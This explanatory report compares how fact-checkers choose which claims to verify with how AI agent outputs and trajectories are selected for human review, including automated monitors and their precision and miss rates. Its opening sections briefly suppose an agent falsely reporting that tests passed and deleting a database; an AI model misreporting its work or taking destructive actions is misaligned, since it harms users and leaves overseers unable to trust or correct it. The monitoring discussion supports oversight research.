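# How fact-checkers choose what to check, and whether AI outputs can be chosen for human review in the same way

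## Fact-checking organisations and the human review of AI

Fact-checking means establishing whether a factual statement is true and setting out the evidence. Checkers on a magazine's staff correct articles before they are published. Independent organisations, and separate desks inside newspapers and broadcasters, investigate statements that politicians or social media users have already made in public, and publish a verdict on each one they check. They come across far more doubtful statements than they have time for, so they have to choose a few to investigate.

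AI developers and their customers have a similar problem. Chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line) produce more text and take more steps than any staff could review, so people have to choose a small part to examine. Fact-checkers have been making this kind of choice for longer, which is a reason to study their methods.

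### Checking before and after publication

In-house checking is the older kind of fact-checking. Juneja and Mitra (2022), in *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking*, interviewed 26 people from 16 fact-checking teams on four continents. They give *Time* magazine as an early example, which set up a research department to verify every word before an issue went out. An in-house checker receives a draft with the reporter's source material and verifies every line, including the spelling of names, the dates and each phrase that makes a claim. If all goes well, errors are corrected before publication and readers never learn of them. Checkers don't verify the writer's opinions, but they do look at the context around them. Claims too vague to check are cut. One checker described a long argument over a sentence saying that America was more divided than ever, because no source could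 settle it.

Fact-checking a magazine takes a great deal of labour. McIntosh (2025), who heads the checking department at *The New Yorker*, writes in *Trust is a fragile plant* that thirty people, almost all of them full-time, check the one magazine. They contact every person and organisation that a story mentions unless there is a good reason not to. Helfand (2025), a staff writer, admits in *Vaunted* to handing in that article with 79 errors, and estimates that a writer spends about a dozen hours on the phone with the checker.

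In-house checkers set priorities mostly to decide the order in which they check an article's claims. Some of those who spoke to Juneja and Mitra work to a fixed deadline and start with whatever will take longest, such as a claim that requires a public-records request. Another, with no strict deadline, starts with the claims that look wrong. In both cases, they also check the rest of the article.

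External fact-checkers cannot work like that. As McIntosh puts it, "no outfit can scrutinise every statement by every politician", and none wants to. They also check other people's statements, which are already in circulation, so they cannot simply fix them.

### The path of an external fact-check

Juneja and Mitra describe the external workflow step by step. They found their interviewees through Twitter and personal contacts in 2020 and 2021, so their account is better evidence of what such teams do than of how common each practice is.

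Fact-checking starts with monitoring, which is among its most tedious parts. Fact-checkers read tips that the public sends to WhatsApp lines and email addresses, which help them learn what is circulating in private groups. They keep watch lists of accounts that have spread falsehoods before, run searches by hand, and hear from stringers, who are part-time reporters familiar with what is circulating in their own region and language. Organisations that partner with Facebook also get a queue of suspect posts that are gaining attention there.

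When a fact-checker finds something to check, they isolate the exact claim and pitch it to a news desk editor, with a plan for proving or disproving it. The editor approves or rejects the pitch based largely on the claim's reach and likely harm, and rejected claims get no verdict.

If the editor agrees, the fact-checker saves a copy of the post in a web archive, because people often delete a claim once someone has challenged it. The fact-checker then tries to find out who first shared it, and in what context. After that, they consult official statistics and scientific papers, call experts, and run reverse image searches to see where a photograph appeared earlier. Luck and patience also play a part. One team found the full version of a shortened video because a woman had posted the link in the comments.

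The fact-checker then labels the claim. Organisations have no common standard for labels. Some use a five-point scale from true to completely false, while others give one to four Pinocchios. The draft goes through two or three rounds of copy-editing, each by a different editor. The first editor checks whether the evidence supports the verdict and sends the draft back if it does not. Later rounds deal with the language and with making the piece worth reading. The organisation publishes the result with links to all its sources so that readers can repeat the investigation. If the verdict is "false", it also asks the person or body responsible for a correction.

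*Our Process* (2025), published by FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center in the United States, says that staff approach the person who made a claim before doing their own research, and place the burden of proof on that person. If the supporting material shows that the statement is accurate, they drop it. Nobody can therefore use the site's archive to work out how often politicians get things right. Before an article is published, a fact-checker reads it word by word, and in most cases four people who had no part in the reporting or writing have also reviewed it. FactCheck.org thus checks all of its own text, but is highly selective about which of other people's statements it checks.

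### A small and shrinking workforce

Few people work as fact-checkers. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries on 1 June 2026 for the Duke Reporters' Lab, which has tracked the field since 2014. That is more than twice as many as ten years ago, but growth slowed sharply in 2022, and in 2025 only ten projects opened while more than thirty stopped. *The Washington Post* ended its Fact Checker column after almost twenty years, when its longtime author took a buyout.

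Most of the surviving organisations are tiny. The International Fact-Checking Network, which keeps a code of principles for the field, surveyed its signatories in February 2026, and 141 organisations in 71 countries replied, more than three-quarters of the membership. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) gives these figures:

| Organisations in 2025 | Share |
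|---|---|
| Budget under $500,000 | 74.5% |
| Budget of $20,000 or less | 14.2% |
| Ten or fewer full-time staff | 61.7% |
| Five or fewer full-time staff | 35.5% |
| Cut full-time staff during the year | 38.3% |
| Added full-time staff during the year | 23.4% |
| Financially vulnerable or in crisis | 76% |

Of the fact-checking organisations surveyed, 84% have no more full-time staff than the thirty people in *The New Yorker*'s checking department. The share with ten or fewer staff has fallen from 73.7% a year earlier. Because more organisations cut staff than hired, the fall may be due more to which organisations survived and answered the survey than to growth.

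Their output is correspondingly modest. In the previous year's census, Ryan counted about 38,000 articles with ClaimReview tags that fact-checkers published in the first five months of 2025. The tags help search engines recognise a fact-check. That is about 250 articles a day worldwide, or about four a week for each active project. The real number is higher, since not every organisation uses the tags, but it is probably still modest. The same small staffs often also do research, run training and campaign against the causes of recurring falsehoods.

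The main shock to fact-checkers' funding came in January 2025, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. Under the programme, Meta sent suspect posts to partner fact-checkers, who chose which to check by their own editorial standards, as PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, explained at the time. Meta then showed the posts they found false or misleading to fewer people. Meta said it was stopping because expert fact-checkers had biases of their own and too much content ended up being fact-checked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta replaces fact-checking with X-style community notes* (2025). Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to posts.

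Outside the United States the programme continued, but the funding shrank. The International Fact-Checking Network found that Meta's share of the average organisation's revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, and that more than half of the organisations it surveyed depended on a single source for at least half their income. Advertising and readership are also under pressure. Jacobson (2026) reports in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* that the network's director complained at the field's annual conference in June 2026 that AI-generated summaries were among the things undermining its members' business models.

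More cuts may follow. In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It gave no date for a full launch, according to Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged the company not to replace fact-checking with the notes, partly because the users who write them often rely on published fact-checks.

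### What human review of AI involves

Human review of AI means that a person examines an AI system's outputs, actions or self-reports. The program a coding agent writes is an output. Running a command to install that program on a server is an action, a step that takes effect outside the conversation. A self-report is a statement by the system about its own conduct, reasoning, confidence or inner states, such as the agent's claim that all the tests passed. That claim can be false even if the program is good.

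The reviewer may be the user, a member of the developer's staff, or an outside evaluator such as a research group or a government institute. Outside evaluators usually have to work with whatever access and records the developer grants. Review can happen before or after an AI's output or action takes effect. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long relied on users to review actions beforehand. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, by default, the program waited for the user's approval before it ran a command or modified a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default on most plans instead, and explained the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

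OpenAI has had its own staff review AI outputs after the fact. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that, over five months, the company ran an automated monitor over tens of millions of internal coding trajectories, each the full record of an agent's messages and actions on one task. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers. Many of these came from employees who were deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. By a rough estimate, people reviewed fewer than one case in ten thousand.

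The difference in timing resembles the one between in-house and external fact-checking, and it can matter more for AI. A newspaper can correct a false sentence the next day. If an agent has deleted the only copy of a database, a reviewer who reads the trajectory a day later can explain the loss but cannot recover the data.

### Triage, precision and miss rate

Triage, a term from emergency medicine, means deciding which cases get scarce expert attention and in what order. News desk editors triage pitches. At AI companies, an automated monitor often makes the first selection, and two numbers measure how well it works.

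Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks in a day and does something harmful in 50 of them. A monitor flags 160 of the tasks, including 40 of the harmful ones. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, is 40 out of 160, or 25%. Its miss rate, the share of harmful cases it fails to flag, is 10 out of 50, or 20%. A more sensitive setting would usually lower the miss rate but give people more false alarms to read.

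Suppose the staff can read only 80 trajectories a day. If they take the flagged cases in no particular order, they will reach about 20 of the harmful ones. The monitor and staff together then miss 30 out of 50, or 60%, even if the reviewers never make a mistake. If the monitor also ranks the cases well enough that the first 80 include 32 harmful ones, the combined miss rate falls to 36%. Without a monitor, 80 trajectories chosen at random would contain fewer than 0.5 harmful cases on average.

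Precision is fairly easy to measure, because reviewers see how each case they open turns out. The miss rate is much harder to measure, because it depends on cases that nobody reviewed. In the invented example, ten of the 50 harmful cases are among the 9,840 trajectories that the monitor never flagged, but in practice nobody would know that there were 50. Fact-checkers have the same problem with the claims they never chose to check.

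Editors at fact-checking organisations have working rules for choosing the few claims that a person should check. Can the people responsible for AI systems use the same rules to choose which outputs, actions and self-reports a person should examine? Do those rules still help when a single company has tens of millions of trajectories to choose from?

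## Check-worthiness: how editors decide which claims to verify

A claim's check-worthiness is how much it merits a fact-checker's time. Editors judge this before anyone has done the research, so it can't depend on whether the claim turns out to be false. Plenty of false statements, such as a wrong date in a parish newsletter, aren't worth a day's work, and some true ones are worth checking. In *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) looked at articles from 2016 to 2022. On Snopes, an American site that largely follows its readers' interests, 28.65% of the articles rated the claim true or mostly true, compared with 10.95% at PolitiFact.

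Newsworthiness is closer to check-worthiness. Many fact-checkers trained as journalists, and they favour claims that are recent, concern events nearby or come from someone well known. But a speech can lead the news and contain only opinions, which leaves a fact-checker nothing to check. *What makes a claim checkworthy?* (2025) draws on interviews with ten German and Austrian fact-checkers and on 9,189 links to claims in fact-checks. It lists some criteria specific to fact-checking, such as whether evidence can settle the claim and what its originator intended.

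Virality, meaning how fast and how far a claim spreads, is only one factor in deciding which claims to verify. A joke may reach millions of people without misleading any of them. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (Liu, Gwizdka and Lease, 2024) lists ten factors collected from earlier research, including spread, likely falsity, how hard the claim would be to check, how readily people would believe it, and whether someone has already checked it.

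Most of the evidence on how editors weigh such factors comes from interviews. Juneja and Mitra's interviewees included the editors who approve or reject pitches. Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (*Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*, 2023) interviewed eight people in late 2021, some at Full Fact, an independent British organisation, and some at a mainstream British news organisation. Sehat, Li and colleagues (*Misinformation as a Harm*, 2024) interviewed 23 fact-checkers in 15 countries. Eighteen worked in organisations with more than twelve employees, so small teams are under-represented. Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (*Autonomation, not Automation*, 2022) interviewed nine people at five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations in the winter of 2021–22.

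All four teams gathered their material during the pandemic, when fact-checkers spent much of their time on vaccine rumours, and this may have made physical harm rank higher among the criteria. But Full Fact's account of how it chooses claims, published in April 2025, still emphasises prominence, reach and harm, as its editor did when speaking to Procter and colleagues (Full Fact, 2025).

### Verifiability

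Most editors start by asking whether evidence could settle the claim. *The truth game* (Cazzamatta, 2025), which draws on 40 interviews and an analysis of 3,154 debunking articles across eight countries, splits this question into two tests. A claim is checkable if it is the kind of statement that evidence can settle. It is verifiable if enough evidence exists and the fact-checker can get it. A claim about the number of prisoners in a secret jail is checkable, but perhaps nobody outside the jail can verify it.

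Fact-checkers can't check opinions, predictions or vague statements. A South African fact-checker gave Sehat and colleagues the example of a claim that a lot of people want to ban guns. Nobody can check that without knowing how many people count as "a lot". An editor in Juneja and Mitra's study refused to take on disputes that were one person's word against another's, because the result would be hearsay.

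Whether a claim can be verified depends partly on who is trying to verify it. A fact-checker at a small Ukrainian organisation told Sehat and colleagues of asking a large international company for comment and getting no reply. A bigger newsroom might have got one. Fact-checkers also tend to put off claims that take a long time to check until they have dealt with the easier ones, and since new claims arrive every day, some of those put off are presumably never checked.

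### Speaker, spread and repetition

Fact-checkers are more likely to check a claim when the speaker is prominent. Full Fact would rather correct the Prime Minister on national radio than a councillor on a local station, and its editor told Procter and colleagues that the team considers whether a claim was on a newspaper's front page or on page 36. The main reason is that more people hear or see the claim, but a famous person can also bring it to a new kind of audience. A news editor in the same study mentioned the tennis player Novak Djokovic, whose remarks against vaccines reached followers who probably had no contact with conspiracy theories and who saw him as a healthy role model.

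Organisations differ in how much weight they give to who made a claim. Cazzamatta found that independent organisations and the fact-checking desks of established media put more emphasis on prominent sources than global news agencies do. In another study, *Fact-Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators* (Cazzamatta, 2025), between 90% and 100% of articles at each agency except the German agency dpa dealt with online rumours. Hrckova and colleagues report that some fact-checkers like to check influencers' claims, while others avoid doing so because they expect a backlash from followers.

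Fact-checkers judge how widely a claim has spread by looking at likes, comments and shares, and at whether it has appeared in other languages. One fact-checker told Procter and colleagues that a post with many retweets and comments deserves attention, whereas a post that people tweet around but don't engage with probably isn't causing much discussion.

Reach has an advantage over other criteria in editorial meetings because editors can measure it. According to *What makes a claim checkworthy?*, fact-checkers also discuss how much a claim matters to people's lives, but they have no figures to support that judgement, and reach has a clearer effect on the final decision. They notice much of the alternative-media content they check only once people share it on social media, where they can count the shares. Claims in encrypted chats are at a disadvantage because fact-checkers can't count shares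 there. Share counts also show a claim's reach only after it has spread. One Central European fact-checker told Hrckova and colleagues that the team needed an alert when something begins to spread, before it goes viral. Developers have tried to automate this.

Full Fact is also more likely to check a claim that it has seen often or expects to see again. Its staff have found well over 50 instances of people confusing the number of cases on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of patients, who may each be waiting for several treatments. Checking a repeated claim is more useful, and it takes less work once the research has been done. A recurring error may also call for a campaign against its source.

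Repetition can also take the form of different claims that fit the same larger story, and many of Sehat and colleagues' interviewees watch for these. One described a doctored picture of the boxer Mike Tyson in a T-shirt with an anti-vaccination emblem. The picture hardly matters as a joke, but it might suggest to someone who already distrusts vaccines that a famous man agrees. An editor who judged each picture separately could dismiss a hundred such pictures and overlook their combined effect.

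### Harm

All 23 people interviewed by Sehat and colleagues said they would prioritise misinformation that could lead to physical harm, mainly false medical advice and rumours that provoke violence against a group. Harm to society, such as a loss of trust in elections, came next, and several interviewees said it concerned them because violence can follow. The editors in Juneja and Mitra's study also counted mental harm and the loss of social standing.

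The size of the harm depends on how many people act on a claim and how badly each of them suffers. One of Sehat and colleagues' interviewees said that even a small harm grows if lots of people act on the claim. Two cases that Procter and colleagues heard about show how a team weighs the number of people affected against the severity of the harm to each.

On national television, a presenter and a guest said that 90% of people in hospital with COVID-19 were unvaccinated. The true figure was about 36%. The claim had a large audience and people had made it many times, but the fact-checker thought it would probably do less harm, because the speakers were using the wrong number to support good advice to get vaccinated. In the other case, a well-known author wrote in a weekly magazine that vaccines can't stop the virus from spreading. Fewer people would see this claim, but the fact-checker considered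 it much more dangerous, because the author had built a careful argument from data, and readers who took it seriously might decide that vaccination was pointless.

The author's sentence could also mean either that vaccines don't prevent every infection, which was true, or that they make no difference to the spread, which was false. The fact-checker concluded from the rest of the article that the author meant the second. So the team had to interpret the claim before it could judge how harmful the claim was.

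### Balance, corrections and money

Full Fact asks whether it is checking claims from a wide range of sources and across the political spectrum. Unlike the other criteria, balance applies to the whole selection. An editor whose team has checked four government ministers this week has a reason to look for a claim from the opposition, regardless of that claim's merits. Balance can conflict with reach and harm, because parties may not make equally serious errors at the same rate. Choosing claims for balance is also one reason a count of verdicts can't measure a politician's overall honesty.

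Full Fact also considers whether it can get the speaker or publisher to correct a claim, and whether a check would add to its evidence about a wider problem. As a Meta partner, it could also attach information directly to posts. An error in a newspaper that publishes corrections may therefore deserve different treatment from the same error on an anonymous website. Speed also affects how useful a check is. During a week of fast-moving protests, the South African fact-checker felt pressure to publish at once because a check published a week later would no longer be timely.

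Some reasons for choosing a claim have little to do with its merits. Some fact-checkers told Sehat and colleagues that their platform partners paid them for each completed piece, which encouraged them to write as many as possible. Others felt pressure to check whatever was already on the front pages, because that brings visitors to the site. Some of the people Hrckova and colleagues interviewed also considered how much an author liked the topic.

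### The rule against amplification

A fact-check repeats the claim it refutes, often to people who had never heard of it. Many editors therefore refuse to check a false claim that has hardly spread. One of Juneja and Mitra's interviewees asks whether a post has just one share, because a fact-check would then only amplify it. AkhbarMeter's *Fact-checking methodology* states that the organisation does not verify claims with limited circulation. Cazzamatta's interviewees required a claim to be sufficiently viral, as well as checkable and verifiable, before they would check it.

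Low spread thus counts against a claim twice. It makes the claim less urgent, and it makes publication riskier.

In its guide for reporters, the University of Wisconsin's Center for Journalism Ethics (2024) warns that disinformers plant rumours on social media hoping a large outlet will pick them up, and that even an article on FactCheck.org is a serious win for the disinformers. It advises reporters to wait until the information matters to people outside the community where it began.

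First Draft, a non-profit that trained journalists to deal with misinformation, called the moment when silence stops being the better choice the tipping point. First Draft's *Vaccine Insights Study Companion* (2021) has a checklist for recognising it, whose initials spell POINT:

- Platforms: has the claim jumped to a second platform?
- Outlets: have other newsrooms covered it?
- Influencers: has anyone with a large following passed it on?
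- Numbers: how many people are liking, sharing or commenting on it?
- Travel: has it spread beyond the community where it started?

Waiting also has risks. KFF's *From Margins to Mainstream* points out that unchecked misinformation can leave an information void, in which people looking for the truth find nothing reliable. The American Press Institute recounts that when Whitney Phillips interviewed journalists about this problem, they would list the dangers of amplification and then immediately list the dangers of doing nothing.

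Procter and colleagues report that fact-checkers at the news organisation spent months following claims about ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some people promoted as a COVID-19 treatment, before they published. The claims crossed the threshold when large interest groups took them up and people started rushing out to buy the drug. By then, some of the harm that the fact-checkers wanted to prevent had presumably begun.

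Interviews can document fact-checkers' fear of amplifying a claim, but they can't show how often a fact-check actually spreads one. The rule may well be sound, but it is a precaution, and the people who follow it seldom find out what would have happened if they had published sooner.

### How ad hoc the process is

Full Fact says that choosing claims is "not an exact science", and few of Sehat and colleagues' interviewees described any systematic method. Some teams argue until they agree, while others let each fact-checker choose and ask a senior colleague when in doubt. At both organisations in Procter and colleagues' study, staff propose claims at the start of the day and discuss who made them, how widely people have shared them and what harm they could do. At one of them, a news organisation, an editor then decides which to pursue.

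None of the five organisations that Hrckova and colleagues studied had general guidelines for selecting claims. Staff considered a claim's impact on society important but estimated it by intuition. Most organisations lacked the capacity to analyse how their fact-checks affected readers, so an editor with poor intuition has little chance of discovering it.

Liu and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they watched 16 professional fact-checkers choose claims. The fact-checkers used a search tool the researchers had built, with sliders for verifiability, likely falsity, likely harm and public interest. In a survey beforehand, they had rated all four factors as important, with averages between 4.44 and 4.81 out of 5. But over the whole task, they gave verifiability an average weight of 0.77 and public interest only 0.39.

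From the interviews and the slider records, Liu and colleagues inferred that participants followed an implicit order. Participants first checked whether a claim met a required condition, usually verifiability. They then weighed context-dependent factors, such as harm and public interest, against each other. Last, they considered lesser factors, such as curiosity about why something might be true. After verifiability, a few went straight to whether the claim was likely to be false, because their partnerships with social media platforms gave priority to false claims. Three participants from India put harm before verifiability.

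Liu and colleagues think they found a pattern that Sehat and colleagues hadn't because they observed behaviour in their own study as well as asking about it. That is plausible, but a tool with four separate sliders may encourage people to take the factors one at a time, and the sample of 16 was small. The two findings are also compatible, because fact-checkers can ask questions in roughly the same order without having an agreed way to decide whether a moderately harmful claim with a million views should come before a very harmful one with a thousand.

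Sehat and colleagues developed a questionnaire to make judgements of harm more systematic. They call it FABLE, after its five dimensions:

| Dimension | Example of what the fact-checker asks |
|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Does the message attack trust in elections, science or the news media? |
| Actionability | Does it call for action, or identify a person whom others could hurt? |
| Believability | Is there a lack of good public information that refutes it? |
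| Likelihood of spread | Do the people sharing it have a broad reach? |
| Exploitativeness | Does it play on fear, or address children or elderly people? |

They compare two example posts. One says that women who take a COVID-19 vaccine can't get pregnant, and in the other a political candidate accuses a rival of sexual assault. Neither calls for action, and both are likely to spread. The vaccine post may be more believable, depending on its tone and audience, while the accusation could divide society more because it touches on an election.

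FABLE doesn't rank the two. Sehat and colleagues argue that people can often say which of two similar claims is more urgent, but that each organisation has to set its own policy for choosing between different kinds of harm, such as injury to women's health and damage to one person's reputation. One of the four experts who reviewed the questionnaire warned against adding up the scores. Sehat and colleagues acknowledge that four reviewers are too few to validate the questionnaire. Filling it in also takes time that small teams may not have.

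### Cunliffe-Jones's harm model

In *Fact-checking what matters* (2026), Peter Cunliffe-Jones of the University of Westminster proposes a stricter procedure. He defines harm as an injury to the interests of a person, a group or society that others can verify objectively, such as illness, violence, a distorted public policy or damage to a business. A false belief or a passing emotion isn't enough. Before fact-checkers say a claim could contribute to harm, they need evidence from past research that claims of that type have contributed to such harm, and evidence that the conditions for it exist now. To check whether those conditions exist, they ask three questions in turn.

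The first test is whether believing the claim would give people a substantively false understanding. A report of an air crash that names the wrong type of plane still gives readers an accurate idea of what happened, so the fact-checker records no potential for harm from misinformation. A report that names the wrong winner of an election would give readers a substantively false understanding, and so would a true statement taken misleadingly out of context.

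Fact-checkers then ask whether enough people believe the claim to cause the harm in question. The number needed may range from one to thousands, depending on the harm. People's comments and behaviour are the best evidence of belief. Without such evidence, the fact-checker considers how plausible the claim is, how easy it is to take in, whether it repeats a familiar story, how strongly it appeals to emotion and how credible its source appears.

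Finally, they ask whether people who believe the claim are able and motivated to act on it. If so, the harm could be imminent. Otherwise, it may still come later if people keep repeating the claim.

Some claims can do harm even if nobody believes them, and fact-checkers look for these before they consider how many people believe a claim. Cunliffe-Jones gives three examples. A falsehood about a traumatic event can damage the mental health of someone who lived through it. A false headline can serve as bait to spread a computer virus. A wrong number can affect a bureaucratic procedure without anyone considering whether it is true.

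An editor could apply the model to the rumour about vaccines and pregnancy. Someone who believed the rumour would be wrong about a central fact, so it meets the test of substantive falsity. The editor would also look for research showing that similar rumours have put people off vaccines. Some harm may not depend on belief, since the post could distress a woman who has recently had a miscarriage even if she doubts it.

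How many people must believe the rumour depends on which harm the editor is considering. One woman who believes it could refuse the vaccine and fall seriously ill, but it would take many more believers to lower vaccination enough to cause an outbreak. Comments from people who say they have cancelled their appointments would be good evidence that they believe the rumour and are motivated to act on it. The editor should give the rumour high priority in a town where a vaccination campaign starts next week, because women there can act on it immediately. Where no vaccine is available yet, they can't, so the editor might keep watching the rumour until a campaign approaches.

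The Pizzagate case shows why it matters how many people must act on a false claim to cause harm. In 2016, many thousands of Americans believed that powerful people were abusing children in the cellar of a Washington pizza restaurant. Nearly all of them did nothing about it, but one man attacked the restaurant with a gun. That kind of harm takes only one person, while a consumer boycott needs thousands of participants to hurt a large company.

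If one believer is enough for an act of violence, as in this case, almost any accusation with a sizeable audience meets the condition about numbers. The editor then has to rely on capacity and motivation, which means guessing whether one unknown person among thousands is about to become violent.

Cunliffe-Jones developed the model from a study of 250 claims that fact-checkers had already found to be inaccurate or misleading. The study compared claims that had contributed to harm with outwardly similar ones that had not. This is a sensible way to look for differences, but the sample leaves out every claim that fact-checkers passed over, and some of those may have done harm in ways the model doesn't cover. The model also relies on evidence from the fact-check itself to establish that a claim is false, so an editor who is still deciding whether to order a fact-check can only judge this provisionally.

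Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying out the model since 2024. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison studied the 2024 trial and concluded that the process can help direct limited resources to the most urgent claims. This is evidence that fact-checkers find the model useful, but it doesn't show that the model's forecasts are accurate. Cunliffe-Jones says that independent researchers still need to compare the predictions with real-world outcomes, that more experts from different disciplines and countries need to review the theory and criteria, and that someone needs to test how consistently different people apply them.

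The model covers only harm, so it can conflict with other reasons for checking a claim. Under it, confusing patients with cases on waiting lists would count as harmful only if it had an effect such as distorting health policy. Full Fact has corrected the error many times anyway, because it keeps coming back and is easy to correct.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a post tells parents to treat a child's fever with a poisonous household product. A child could die if even one parent believes it, but an editor following the amplification rule would leave the post alone if only one person had shared it. An Indian fact-checker in Liu and colleagues' study would take the risk and check a very harmful claim before it went viral, because if the newsroom is discussing it, other people probably are too. The same fact-checker noted that a claim sent to the team's WhatsApp line must already be circulating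 to some extent, even if a search of public posts finds almost nothing.

The editor can avoid much of the conflict by deciding separately whether to investigate a claim and whether to publish a fact-check, because only publication can amplify the claim. The team can research the claim immediately and reply privately to the person who asked. One fact-checker told Juneja and Mitra that their organisation answers WhatsApp queries with whatever information it has, even when it has no published article to send. For narratives of low or medium risk, KFF recommends giving people accurate facts before the false claim reaches them, without repeating it. A general article on treating a fever safely could do that here. If the post starts to spread between platforms, the team will have a full fact-check ready to publish. However, a team of five can't investigate many claims for articles it may never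 publish.

The opposite problem is a popular claim that no source can settle. Millions of people might share a post saying that a religious minority is secretly plotting to take over the country. The post would score highly on spread and harm, but most editors would still decline to check it, because they require a claim to be verifiable however high it scores on other criteria. As a result, an accusation can go unchecked because it is too vague to refute. Sehat and colleagues concede that many potentially harmful comments and conspiracy theories are of this kind.

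Another Indian participant in Liu and colleagues' study said that when something is really harmful, the team will try to balance it with other relevant opinions even if it can't fact-check it directly. This may help prevent violence, but it produces no verdict and depends on which opinions the team chooses, so it is closer to ordinary journalism or peacemaking than to fact-checking.

The team can also check part of the claim. If the post includes a photograph of an alleged secret meeting, the team can find out where the picture came from. It then has to label the result carefully, since readers may take "false" as a verdict on the whole accusation. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, criticised fact-checkers for a related fault, treating a statement that contains several facts as if it contained only one.

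### How far organisations agree

Fact-checking organisations covering the same politicians can choose largely different statements, which suggests that check-worthiness is not a clear property of claims. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election, and found that only one statement in ten had been checked by both. However, the samples were unequal, which limited the possible overlap. Lee and colleagues (2023), in their *Matching claims appendix*, put them at 1,178 articles from PolitiFact and 325 from the *Post*. Even if PolitiFact had checked everything the *Post* did, the *Post* could have matched only about 28% of PolitiFact's articles.

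Lee and colleagues compared a larger set of fact-checks, 11,639 by Snopes and 10,710 by PolitiFact. Only 749 of the Snopes claims, or 6.4%, had a match at PolitiFact. The two organizations agreed far more on verdicts for these claims than on which claims to check. Their ratings were identical in 521 cases. Most of the other 228 differed for harmless reasons, such as different rating scales or slightly different versions of a claim, and Lee and colleagues found only one real contradiction.

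Although small, an overlap of 6.4% is probably much more than chance would produce. If PolitiFact had picked its claims at random from a pool it shared with Snopes, the pool would have had to contain only about 167,000 claims over more than six years for PolitiFact to match 6.4% of the Snopes claims. Cunliffe-Jones estimates that hundreds of thousands of false claims circulate every day. Even if most of those are copies or trivial, the two organisations seem to have shared some standards.

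Fact-checkers also try not to repeat one another's work. Hrckova and colleagues found that they regard duplication as a problem and search for existing fact-checks from other organisations before they begin. A claim that one organisation has checked becomes less check-worthy for the next, so two editors with identical standards could produce quite different lists. A better test of agreement than comparing those lists would be to give several editors the same hundred claims and ask each to choose five.

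Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, show that the overlap between two fact-checkers' selections depends on how many claims each one checks. During Donald Trump's first term as president, the *Washington Post* tried to catalogue all of his false or misleading claims and recorded 30,573 entries, while PolitiFact continued to check claims selectively. Markowitz and colleagues took 513 of Trump's statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, and found 77.4% of them in the *Post*'s database. The reverse overlap was tiny, because 513 statements could account for less than 2% of the *Post*'s entries. An organisation that tries to check everything will include most of what a selective organisation chooses, regardless of how the latter makes its choices.

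Critics worry more about political bias in which claims get chosen than about how much fact-checkers' choices overlap. Markowitz and colleagues repeated part of their comparison for the first 100 days of Joe Biden's presidency, and the results didn't fit the idea that ideology explained the differences in selection. But because the analysis compared fact-checkers with each other, it can't show whether they share a bias.

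The same issue came up in an earlier dispute over fact-checkers' methods. Uscinski and Butler had attacked those methods as a whole, including the practice of rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate. Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler's own evidence suffered from the selection effects they complained of, because they had drawn examples from several outlets that didn't check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also argued that agreement between fact-checkers was a sign of their accuracy. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that shared political biases could explain the agreement just as well as shared access to the truth.

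This objection is fairly weak when applied to verdicts, because fact-checkers publish their sources and readers can examine the evidence themselves. It is stronger when applied to selection. If two editors share a blind spot, both will pass over the same claims, and neither will publish anything that would let a reader notice the omission.

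## Claim-centric and advocacy-centric work

Juneja and Mitra distinguish two kinds of fact-checking. Short-term, claim-centric work informs the public by debunking misleading claims one at a time. Long-term, advocacy-centric work tries to stop the sources of recurring falsehoods and improve information in general. It includes research into how falsehoods spread, pressure for better official statistics, training, literacy campaigns, and alliances with other organisations and internet companies.

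The distinction came out of their 26 interviews. Juneja and Mitra began with fact-checkers and editors, the roles that earlier research had described, and learned from them that other people were involved too. They recruited some of those people as well, and interviewed each participant for about an hour and a half. After coding the transcripts separately and comparing the results, they settled on six roles:

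| Role | Main tasks | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Editors | Approve pitches and check drafts | Claim-centric |
| External fact-checkers | Find public claims, investigate them and write verdicts | Claim-centric |
| In-house fact-checkers | Verify their own publication's articles before they appear | Claim-centric |
| Social media managers | Circulate fact-checks and measure what readers click on | Claim-centric |
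| Investigators and researchers | Trace persistent campaigns and study how well fact-checks work | Advocacy-centric |
| Advocators | Press for better data, train fact-checkers and build coalitions | Advocacy-centric |

The roles describe tasks more than jobs. One participant did both editorial and advocacy work, and another, whom the study classes as an advocator, was a partnerships manager. Only a few organisations, such as Full Fact and Code for Africa, have a separate team of investigators, and some organisations do no long-term work. Most teams in the study belonged to the International Fact-Checking Network or worked closely with its members, so advocacy may be less common elsewhere.

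### From a single claim to a pattern

One investigator told Juneja and Mitra that the fact-checking team refers a type of misinformation to the investigators when it appears every day, because debunking each instance won't help. Data analysts then collect social media posts and map which accounts other users repost most. A forensic team profiles the most important of those accounts to find out where the story started.

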